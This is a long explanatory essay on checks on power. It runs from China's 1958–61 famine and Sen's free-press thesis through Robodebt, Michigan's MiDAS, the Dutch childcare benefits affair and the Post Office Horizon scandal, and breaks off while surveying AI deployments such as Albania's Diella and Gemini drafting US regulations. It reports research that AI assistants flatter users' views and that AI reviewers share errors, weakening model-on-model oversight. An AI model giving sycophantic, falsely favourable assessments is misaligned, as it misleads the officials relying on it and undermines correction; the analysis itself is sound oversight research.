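Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, argue that this problem was central to the famine. In 1958 local officials competed to report implausibly large harvests. In June a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes a hectare, and by September the record claim for rice had reached around 450 tonnes a hectare, in Guangdong. All 22 provinces for which they have figures overstated their output that year, from 13% in Jilin to 308% in Shandong. The leadership responded by reducing the area sown with grain and, in 1959, exporting a record 4.16 million tons of it.

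China's leaders tried to discount exaggerated harvest reports, but not by enough. In a report to Mao, a vice premier allowed for exaggeration and still guaranteed that the 1958 harvest was at least 375 million tons. A later recalculation put it at 200 million. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward at a party meeting in Lushan. Mao purged him, and officials elsewhere went on reporting high yields.

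Fan and colleagues tried to infer what each level of government knew from what it did. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. In the researchers' data for 1954 to 1966, provincial officials were already sending more grain back to the worst-hit areas in 1959. Beijing's transfers did not favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961, after more than 14 million people had died by the researchers' count. Fan and colleagues also dispute that the quota system was inherently rigid. When floods hit Hubei in 1954, Beijing cut the province's quota from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons and sent grain in. In their data, quotas failed to follow the harvest only in 1959 and 1960.

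This test shows convincingly that provincial officials knew, but it is less convincing about Mao, because a leader who knew and didn't care would have left the same record as one who didn't know. Fan and colleagues argue that letting peasants starve would have been political suicide for a party that depended on them, and that Mao reversed the policies once the reports became undeniable. But the historian Frank Dikötter writes in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports of the horror and pushed for more grain anyway. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, also concludes from Chinese archives that the failure soon became evident and that officials deliberately ignored it.

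Better information might have saved millions of people if Fan and colleagues are right, but Dikötter's account implies that only someone with the power to overrule Mao could have. Both readings fit the authority view, but they imply different checks, because an honest reporting channel does not stop a decision-maker who reads the reports and carries on.

### Famine and a free press

The economist Amartya Sen proposed a set of checks that addresses both problems. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he wrote that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. *Democracies and Famines* (2016) attributes this to newspapers that raise the alarm, opposition politicians who criticise the government, and voters who can remove a government that lets people starve.

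"Independent" is an important qualification. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed about 3 million people under British rule. Britain had a parliament and newspapers, but Bengalis could not vote its government out.

Critics have found exceptions after independence too. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) challenges Sen with the 1966–67 famine in Bihar, which happened when India was a democracy with a free press. The Crooked Timber blog post *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) notes that Kenya had avoided famine since independence without being a democracy. This suggests that other arrangements can prevent famine, but it doesn't contradict Sen, who did not say that only democracies avoid it.

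The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark*, by Alex de Waal, compares famines with each country's score for freedom of expression. The deadliest famines, including those in China and North Korea, mostly struck where expression was heavily restricted. The exceptions include Malawi, Niger and southern Sudan in 1988. De Waal points out that, apart from southern Sudan, the famines in freer countries each killed fewer than 100,000 people. Some of those governments lacked the means to act, and in other cases the victims belonged to groups with little political influence.

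That last explanation matches an argument by Plümper and Neumayer (2007) that inaction can be politically rational even for an elected government, for instance when hunger affects only a small share of the population. They expected that famine deaths could occur in democracies but would be fewer than in autocracies, and their cross-country evidence supported this. In 2011, Olivier Rubin found little support for that difference in another cross-country analysis. Sen's absolute claim therefore looks false, unless "functioning" and "substantial" are defined to exclude the counterexamples. The weaker claim, that a free press and elections make huge famines much less likely, has held up fairly well.

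Elections and newspapers also work better against sudden disasters than against slow ones. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and Jean Drèze estimated that India's ordinary death rate was far enough above China's to cause as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine had. Indian newspapers could rouse the public over a famine, but they did not treat chronic malnutrition as news. Wrongful benefit refusals scattered across a country resemble chronic malnutrition more than famine.

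### Does the same hold for deliberate killing?

A famine can result from a bad forecast, but mass killing is usually intentional, so studying it can show whether checks limit the harm rulers intend as well as the harm they cause by mistake.

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel spent decades counting deaths from "democide", his term for murder by governments, which excludes deaths in battle. *Death by Government* (Rummel, 1994) counts about 169 million such deaths from 1900 to 1987, overwhelmingly under regimes with few limits on their power. Rummel concluded that the more power a government has, the more it kills.

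Other researchers dispute the numbers. Rummel collected published estimates that varied widely in quality and chose values between the lowest and the highest. In 2004 the historian Tomislav Dulić argued that the totals for Tito's Yugoslavia were badly inflated because many of the sources were unreliable. Rummel also changed his own total substantially in 2005, when he added 38 million deaths from China's famine. He had left them out because he thought Mao had not intended the famine, but later decided that Mao had known about it. The ranking of regimes is more reliable than the totals, since halving the Soviet and Chinese figures would still leave both far above any democracy's killing of its own citizens, but it doesn't show that weak checks on power caused the killing.

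Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) offers a better test because it compares countries that were all in crisis. Of the 126 internal wars and regime collapses it studies from 1955 to 1997, 35 led to genocide or political mass murder. Crises in autocracies were about three and a half times as likely to end in mass murder as crises in democracies. Autocracy was one of six risk factors, which also included an exclusionary ideology and earlier mass killings. Together, the six factors correctly classified 74% of the crises. Harff measured them a year before the killing began, which reduces the risk of counting a dictatorship that arose during the massacre, though a regime that plans to kill may dismantle its courts several years in advance.

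Matthew Krain's *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (1997) found that upheavals such as civil war predicted the onset of killing better than concentrated power did. *To Kill or to Protect* (2008), by Michael Colaresi and Sabine Carey, found that larger security forces were associated with a higher risk of genocide where the executive was unconstrained, but a lower risk where it was constrained. The effect of European monarchs' abilities also depended on constraints. This evidence suggests that weak constraints are a serious risk factor for mass killing, but that most unconstrained rulers don't commit it and war matters at least as much.

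The men who ran Nazi Germany were intelligent. Before the main trial at Nuremberg, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave 21 of the defendants a German version of a standard intelligence test, on which the population average is 100. Their mean score was 128, and the lowest was 106, scored by the propagandist Julius Streicher. Hermann Göring scored 138, and Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands, scored 141.

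These results refute the idea that high intelligence prevents atrocity, since a single counterexample is enough to do so. They prove very little else, and they cannot show whether intelligence made the crimes more or less likely. Gilbert tested 21 men who had already risen to the top of a modern state, and senior officials anywhere would probably score well. He had no comparison group of German officials who refused to take part, and he could not test Hitler, Himmler or Goebbels, who were dead. The top scorer, the banker Hjalmar Schacht with 143, was one of three defendants whom the court acquitted.

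### Which parts carry over to machines?

The comparison between rulers and AI systems is poor in some respects. A benefits system has no career to protect or fortune to build, and its owner can switch it off. The owner can also test it on thousands of old cases before giving it any authority and rerun every decision it made afterwards, neither of which anyone could do with Mao.

Chinese officials inflated harvest figures in 1958 because their superiors rewarded agreement, and an AI system that learns from rewards can pick up the same habit without feeling afraid. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five leading AI assistants regularly shifted their answers towards what the user seemed to believe, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a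 correct one. Those models are old now, but the incentive exists wherever the person judging an answer also wants an opinion confirmed. A minister who asks a model whether a new policy is working may get an answer as falsely favourable as the 1958 harvest reports. The minister's staff can still be afraid to contradict the model, particularly if the minister bought it.

Unlike a dictator, an AI system has an off switch, but the switch is useful only if somebody knows the system is wrong, has the authority to stop it and has another way to do the work. An office that has dismissed its caseworkers may keep a bad system because the alternative is paying no benefits at all. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for about four years, although ministers could have ended it at any time.

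Obedience is probably more dangerous in a machine than in a person. In 1959, Chinese provincial officials who were afraid to tell Beijing about the famine still returned some grain to the villages. When an order passes through thousands of people, some drag their feet, quietly show mercy or act on local knowledge, which weakens good orders as well as bad ones. Software that applies a quota does none of this unless someone designs it to. A language model may refuse some instructions, but every copy will tend to refuse the same ones.

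Speed matters because errors accumulate until someone stops them. The benefit office from earlier wrongly refuses 3,000 people a year. If it takes six months for someone who can change the system to learn of the problem, 1,500 people will have been wrongly refused by then. If the software instead clears the whole year's claims in one week, all 3,000 refusals go out before the first appeal arrives, even though the error rate is the same. The office could easily prevent this by releasing decisions in batches, but it would lose some of the speed.

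The largest difference between a dictator and an AI system with authority is scale. A dictator needs many officials, who differ in judgement and make different mistakes, while one AI model can fill thousands of posts and make the same mistake in every one. A single repair can then fix them all, whereas nobody could retrain every official in China overnight. But sharing one model across posts also undermines the most common safeguard, which is to have a second decision-maker check the first.

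### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

Suppose two reviewers each get 10% of cases wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1% of cases. If they are identical copies, both are wrong on the full 10%, and the second review is worthless. Real pairs fall in between. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that several decision-makers make on the same cases, and the correlation ρ runs from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for identical ones. The standard formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to AI oversight, is

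both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. With both at 10%, the first term is 0.01 and the rest is ρ × 0.09. A correlation of 0.6 therefore gives 0.01 + 0.054 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

| Correlation of errors | Cases both get wrong | Share of the first reviewer's errors that the second avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
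| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The two middle rows use measured values from Kohli (2026). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine AI models from seven companies on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people per question. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The highest was 0.60, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so using models from different companies did not guarantee different mistakes.

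Kohli converts the average correlation into a number of effectively independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With an average error correlation of 0.391, nine models are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent models. Adding more models of the same kind would not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

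Many of these questions are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But even on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. That estimate is probably too high, because Kohli drew the human votes at random from the pooled answers to each question, which erases any mistake that one person makes consistently.

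Progress in AI may not stop models from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models make fewer mistakes overall, but a second model checking their work may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

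An institution choosing an AI reviewer should probably care more about its accuracy than about whether it comes from a different family than the model it reviews. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 openly available models on true and false statements. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, mostly for reasons other than family. The models judged the same statements separately, and their errors may be more alike when one model reviews what another has written.

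They also describe a way to find shared errors without an answer key, which is to ask each model whether a statement is true and then, separately, whether its opposite is true. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error. A benefit office could ask whether a claimant qualifies and then whether the claimant fails to qualify. But the check misses consistent errors. If both models answer no to the first question and yes to the second about a claimant who does qualify, the check can't distinguish them from two models that are right.

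Correlated errors also make it harder to escape a bad decision by going to someone else. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75 to the power of 20, or 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and even perfect recruiters would have turned them down. But because the models' errors were correlated, a good applicant whom one model misjudged was much less likely to find a firm that judged differently.

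## What happened when governments let flawed automated systems decide?

Simple software has already done serious harm in government. Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and Britain have all paid compensation after officials relied on flawed systems and treated people as debtors, cheats or thieves without good evidence. In Australia and Michigan, the software mostly divided one number by another. The British system kept accounts, and the Dutch system selected files for staff to check. None of these systems was intelligent, so the cases can help show how much damage can result from giving such systems authority, and how much of that damage the software itself caused.

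### How Robodebt invented debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually cover a longer period, often a whole year. Between July 2015 and November 2019, a government scheme later known as Robodebt split the recorded total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher and the person couldn't explain the difference, the government demanded money back.

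Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and claims benefit for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so it assigns A$1,000 to each of the 13 fortnights in which the person earned nothing.

The actual benefit rules are complicated, so suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450, which gives a supposed overpayment of

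13 × A$450 = A$5,850

The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to A$6,435 for a person who owes nothing. Averaging also understates their income by A$1,000 in every fortnight they worked, but this doesn't reduce the false debt because they weren't claiming then. The rule errs in the government's favour for anyone who works part of the year and claims for the rest, which is how unemployment benefit is meant to be used.

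Professor Whiteford, who later analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, warned about averaging in 2017. The flaw was obvious enough that Whiteford had trouble believing it. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

### The same figures with and without a check

For years before Robodebt, the government had been comparing tax records with reported income. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the Royal Commission's overview, which describes the older practice. Staff chose about 20,000 files a year, taking those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the person. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required employers to say what they had paid and when. Staff averaged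 income only in limited circumstances, often because the person agreed that the average was about right.

| | Before 2015 | Manual version, 2015 | Online version, from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handled the case | An officer | An officer | Mostly software |
| Who had to establish fortnightly pay | The officer | The recipient | The recipient |
| What happened if the recipient gave no answer | The officer asked the employer | The government raised a debt from the tax data | The government raised a debt from the tax data |
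| Scale | About 20,000 files a year | Trial | About 20,000 letters a week |

In 2015 (the middle column), staff still handled the cases, but a person's silence was already enough to create a debt. Under the older practice, the officer's duty to find evidence had protected people. Once that duty was gone, having an officer in the process didn't help much.

The 2015 trials showed that only about 40% of people made contact, so officials had good reason to expect that most of the automated debts would be based on averages. By late January 2017, debts were based on averages for 76% of the people who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 recipients. Many had moved house and never saw the letter. Others logged on and correctly confirmed their annual total, but nobody warned them that the system would then average it.

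This comparison comes closest to testing the same flawed rule with and without a check, but the check wasn't the only thing that changed. The government also went back several years and pursued far weaker cases than staff would have picked. Even careful officers would have troubled more innocent people at that scale. Nobody seems to have measured how many false debts the older practice produced either, so the comparison doesn't show how many times worse the automated scheme was.

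The government dropped human review from Robodebt because there were too many cases to check and paying staff to check them would have undercut the promised savings. It had identified 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. At 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed 43 years to review them. The package that contained Robodebt promised savings of A$1.7 billion over five years, most of them from Robodebt itself.

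### Four years of warnings

Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, an acting director in the Department of Social Services called the proposal flawed in November 2014 because the law required fortnightly assessment. In-house lawyers raised the same concern. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the scheme needed no new legislation.

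People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and those who did often won. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment approving the first class-action settlement, Murphy (2021) counted about 29 decisions by May 2017 that rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The department corrected those cases and carried on averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed, but an appeal risked a binding ruling against the whole scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so later claimants had little chance of learning of earlier wins. Individual challenges like these can correct single decisions but are only a very weak check on the rule behind them.

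The national Ombudsman investigated in early 2017 and concluded that the debts the system raised were accurate given the information available. Ministers cited this report against their critics for two years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the cabinet submission in 2015. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised the scheme's development.

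In 2021, Murphy thought incompetence was a more likely explanation than conspiracy, because there was little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. Thousands of documents later came out through the Royal Commission. I would be wary of treating any early account of motive in such cases as final, because the institution holds so much of the evidence.

The scheme ended only after two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019 and the Solicitor-General, the government's top legal adviser, confirmed that averages alone could not prove a debt. Beach (2026) records in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that by then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded that money, paid A$112 million under the 2021 settlement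 and agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more under the 2026 one. The last payments should arrive in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) says Robodebt cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The unlawful debts and the two settlements add up to about the same total, so most of it may be money the government was never owed. But the government did waste money on administration. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* lists A$971 million in costs among government agencies.

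### Michigan averaged wages too

Michigan's unemployment agency made a very similar mistake with a system called MiDAS. Employers reported wages by quarter, but unemployment benefits depend on weekly earnings. If a worker earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then lost the job, averaging over 13 weeks gives $400 for every week, including the nine weeks without work. Robodebt turned this kind of discrepancy into a debt, and MiDAS could also turn it into a finding of fraud with an added penalty.

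Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system made many of these findings with no employee involved. According to the claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit over the system, it sent suspects an online questionnaire and could find fraud if they didn't respond within ten days. Many suspects had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked their accounts. A state audit concluded that the agency needed to explain its accusations better (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016).

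The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from the period and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

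The agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so we can't conclude that having an investigator halved the error rate. Experiments on human reviewers are better evidence of whether they reduce errors.

The 44% figure is more striking. An earlier update, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged wages over the quarter. Staff who accept the same averages as the computer will make the same mistakes, just as one language model may miss another's errors.

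A reversal didn't always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency maintains that most of these people had received too much but had not intended fraud. In the averaging cases, it reversed the finding unless an employer supplied weekly figures, so some of those reversals show only that the agency lacked evidence. Accusing people of fraud without evidence is still a serious failure.

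People could appeal, but appeals settled only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. According to Bridge Michigan, the state auditor found fraud in just 8% of appealed claims, so the appeals process was good at catching errors in the few cases that reached it.

The agency stopped the fully automatic findings in August 2015 but took two more years to finish reviewing them. The cases involved 49,910 people, and refunds exceeded $20.8 million. The state had spent $47 million on MiDAS, according to FOX 17 (2016). It later paid $20 million to settle a class action and awarded a $78 million contract for a replacement.

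### The Dutch officials who worked like a machine

The Dutch childcare benefits affair was only partly an algorithm scandal, though people often describe it as one. From 2013, the tax office used a model that learned from past applications to pick out risky-looking claims for childcare allowance, which staff then checked by hand. The model took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority ruled was discriminatory. But the model only selected claims for investigation, and most of the harm came from what officials did after that.

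The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) traces much of the harm in the childcare allowance scandal to an "all or nothing" rule. If a family received €10,000 in allowance but failed to pay €500 of its own share of the childcare bill, the tax office could demand the whole €10,000, even though the family had already spent it on childcare. A missing signature could have the same result. Poorer families received larger allowances, so they faced larger demands.

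No statute clearly required this. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised that officials could reduce the allowance and judge each case on its merits, and called the strict reading of the law only arguable. The tax office chose the strict reading anyway. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld it until October 2019, so judges applied the same rule to parents who appealed.

Officials applied a second label when they decided that a debt came from "malice or gross negligence". Parents with this label couldn't get a repayment plan based on income and had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received it from 2012 to 2019. In a later random check, 94% of the labels examined failed present-day standards, because officials had no clear evidence, hadn't recorded their reasons or hadn't told the parent what they were. In 2016 an internal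 memo proposed giving the label to everyone who owed more than €3,000, with no individual check, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests. The proposal came from people, not software, and was as crude as anything in Robodebt, though it is unclear whether anyone adopted it.

The legislation also gave officials very little discretion to be lenient. In 2004 advisers recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet rejected it, in effect because the tax office had so many payments to process that it should operate like a machine. In 2013 ministers gave the office €25 million for extra checks on the condition that it recover the same amount every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits, which gave it a financial reason to find errors.

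Ministers received repeated warnings from 2012 onwards, usually as reports about individual cases. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report described the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but officials treated it as an isolated case until 2019. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reports that the Ombudsman had been publishing warnings about harsh fraud policy since 2010. It also quotes testimony that someone had made these decisions on purpose and that they were not automated.

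The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and promised each family at least €30,000, as DutchNews.nl (2021) reported. The total cost has since reached billions of euros. Three years after the resignation, DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) described parents who were still waiting for effective compensation, including a couple trying to get their children back from foster care.

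### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office, a state-owned British company, began installing the Horizon system in 1999 to keep its branches' accounts. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash a branch should hold, but it had no formal authority to decide anything. If the till held less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office generally expected the self-employed sub-postmaster who ran the branch to make up the difference.

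Some of the shortfalls that Horizon reported were false. In 2015 a sub-postmaster at a branch linked to Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record a delivery of £8,000. The screen did not clear, the sub-postmaster pressed the key again, and Horizon entered the delivery four times. The account then showed £32,000 where there was only £8,000, so Horizon reported a shortfall of £24,000. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts, and that staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, could change those accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing.

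English courts made it hard to raise this possibility in a criminal trial. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it burdensome. Courts then went back to an older presumption that a machine was in working order. If a defendant produced evidence that it wasn't, the prosecution had to prove that the system was reliable. But the error logs belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office, and a sub-postmaster usually had no evidence except that the till didn't balance.

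The presumption also confuses how often a system is right overall with how often it is right in the cases that reach court. Suppose that in a given year, sub-postmasters steal a large sum at 20 of 10,000 branches, and bugs create an equally large false shortfall at 20 others. Horizon is right about 99.8% of branches, but the large shortfalls are the cases that end up in court, and half of those are false.

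The presumption probably wasn't decisive on its own. The old requirement had been easy to satisfy, since the House of Lords had accepted in 1993 that a store detective could testify that a shop's tills were working properly. Prosecutors also had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly and to disclose what it knew. The judges concluded that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof, leaving defendants to show that no loss had occurred. The presumption made that reversal easier, and by withholding what it knew, the Post Office kept defendants from correcting it.

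The magazine *Computer Weekly* reported sub-postmasters' complaints in 2009. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that its main expert witness had known about bugs and had not disclosed them. People already convicted didn't learn of this advice until 2020, and meanwhile the Post Office spent years fighting 555 claimants in civil court. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in May 2024. Compensation had passed £1 billion by mid-2025, when the public inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the affair.

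### The rule, the authority or the officials?

Most of Robodebt's false debts would have disappeared if the system had used real fortnightly earnings, if an officer had needed evidence before raising a debt, or if officials had acted on the legal advice of 2014. Because each change alone would have prevented most of the damage, assigning each cause a percentage of the harm would give a total far above 100%.

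The timing of Australia's false debts supports the authority view fairly strongly. The data and the averaging technique existed before 2015, but most of the false debts came after the government let an unchecked average establish a debt. Michigan's case supports that view less well. Investigators there reviewed thousands of cases and still got 44% wrong, mostly because they relied on averages, so a better rule might have helped more than another reviewer.

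The case of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, supports the view that risk comes from the authority given to a flawed system, if authority means actual influence over decisions rather than a formal role. All large accounting systems have bugs, but at most companies these do not lead to anyone going to prison. The Post Office, however, could demand payment, bring its own prosecutions and control the evidence. A law against letting software make decisions would have changed nothing, because people formally made every decision.

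The officials' motives are the hardest part to reconcile with the authority view. Australian ministers wanted savings, Dutch ministers wanted fraudsters caught, and the Post Office wanted its accounting system to be beyond question. One could argue that the software was only a tool, and that these are ordinary cases of people abusing power. That is mostly true of the Dutch affair, because officials did nearly all of the damage by hand. It is less true of Robodebt, where software let officials act on a bad idea at a scale that had previously been too expensive. No government could have checked 866,857 files by hand with the staff it had.

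A more intelligent system might have helped in Robodebt by making checks cheaper. If it could read payslips and contact employers, it might have done the officers' old job on every file at a cost the government would accept. It wasn't needed to expose the scheme's flaw, because the department's lawyers had already done so. But a department that ignored 29 tribunal decisions might also have ignored a better system's findings.

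### Scandals are a biased sample

All four cases became famous because they went badly wrong. Governments also use software to calculate taxes, pensions and benefits for hundreds of millions of people, and systems that work don't prompt public inquiries. Other systems may be failing unnoticed because the people they harm never appeal or don't know that a computer was involved. These cases therefore can't show how often automated decisions fail, or even whether they fail more often than decisions by staff. To find out, researchers would have to choose a sample of systems before anyone knew how they had turned out.

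The same bias affects conclusions about causes. An agency that finds a bad rule early, apologises and refunds the money rarely makes the national news. The failures that become scandals are mostly those in which officials denied the problem for years, so a collection of scandals makes denial look more typical of automated failures than it is.

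## What authority are institutions giving AI in 2025 and 2026?

Most of the recent cases are still running or in court, so they were chosen with less hindsight than Robodebt was. But like the earlier scandals, they are a biased sample.

The consequences of an uncorrected error are a better guide to how much authority an AI system holds than its official title.

| System | Role on paper | If the output is wrong and nobody steps in |
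|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | Government minister | Unclear, because the government has not fully explained the job |
| SKAI, Kazakhstan | Voting member of a state fund's board | One vote goes the wrong way |
| Gemini, US Transportation Department | Drafts regulations | A flawed draft becomes a proposed rule |
| ChatGPT, US humanities grants | Helps staff classify grants | A grant goes on a cancellation list with a false reason beside it |
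| WISeR, US Medicare | Recommends whether to approve treatment | A patient waits or goes without |
| Relief grant checks, South Africa | Decide who qualifies, subject to appeal | A poor person gets no money |
| Mammogram software, Sweden | Advises radiologists | One radiologist reads a scan that needed two |

### A minister and a board member

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI assistant called Diella as minister for public procurement. Until then, Diella had helped people find documents on a government website. Its new job was to assess every bid for a public contract and keep corruption out of the process. The law firm Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) calls the appointment symbolic because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18.

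Almost a year later, the Albanian government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but there is little sign that Diella has made any yet.

The known problems with Diella concern the people around it. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. By August 2026, they had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone. The suspect tenders do not include Diella's development. An actor has also sued the government, alleging that it used her face and voice for Diella's avatar without permission. The government denies this.

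If Diella starts scoring bids, much of the real authority will belong to whoever writes the scoring rules and runs the servers. A company that used to bribe an evaluator could bribe an engineer instead. An audit might catch this, provided the auditor doesn't depend on the agency that runs the system for the records.

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a voting seat on its board in October 2025. The vote gives SKAI formal authority, but it changes the result only when the other members are evenly split. If there were eight human members and each voted by coin toss, they would tie about 27% of the time. Real directors agree far more often, so ties are much rarer. SKAI could probably have more influence through any analysis it gives the directors before they vote, which wouldn't require a seat.

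### Regulations in 20 minutes

The US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini model to write regulations, the investigative newsroom ProPublica learned from department records and six staff members. The department regulates aircraft safety, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, among other things.

More than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December 2025. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, and staff could do the rest. At a meeting the next month, Gregory Zerzan, the department's top lawyer, said getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. "We don't need the perfect rule on XYZ," he said, according to the meeting notes. "We want good enough." He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days.

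Gemini has no formal authority here. Staff edit the draft, the White House reviews it, the public can comment on it, and people harmed by the final rule can challenge it in court. No other system in this group faces so many checks. There is also a reasonable case for speed, since a safety rule that takes three years to write protects nobody in the meantime.

The plan is meant to save time, but careful review takes time. If an office has 1,000 hours a month for checking drafts, it can spend 200 hours on each of five drafts but only 20 on each of fifty. The department has also had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys.

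One employee who saw the demonstration understood that the staff's job would be to proofread. Proofreaders are much better at spotting a wrong figure than a missing requirement. One attendee recalled that Gemini's output in the demonstration looked like a notice of a proposed rule but seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation. Anyone would catch that omission, but fewer people would notice if a pipeline rule left out one type of valve. Later checks may not be independent, because federal agencies already use AI to sort public comments. If similar models draft the rule and sort the objections to it, both could miss the same omission.

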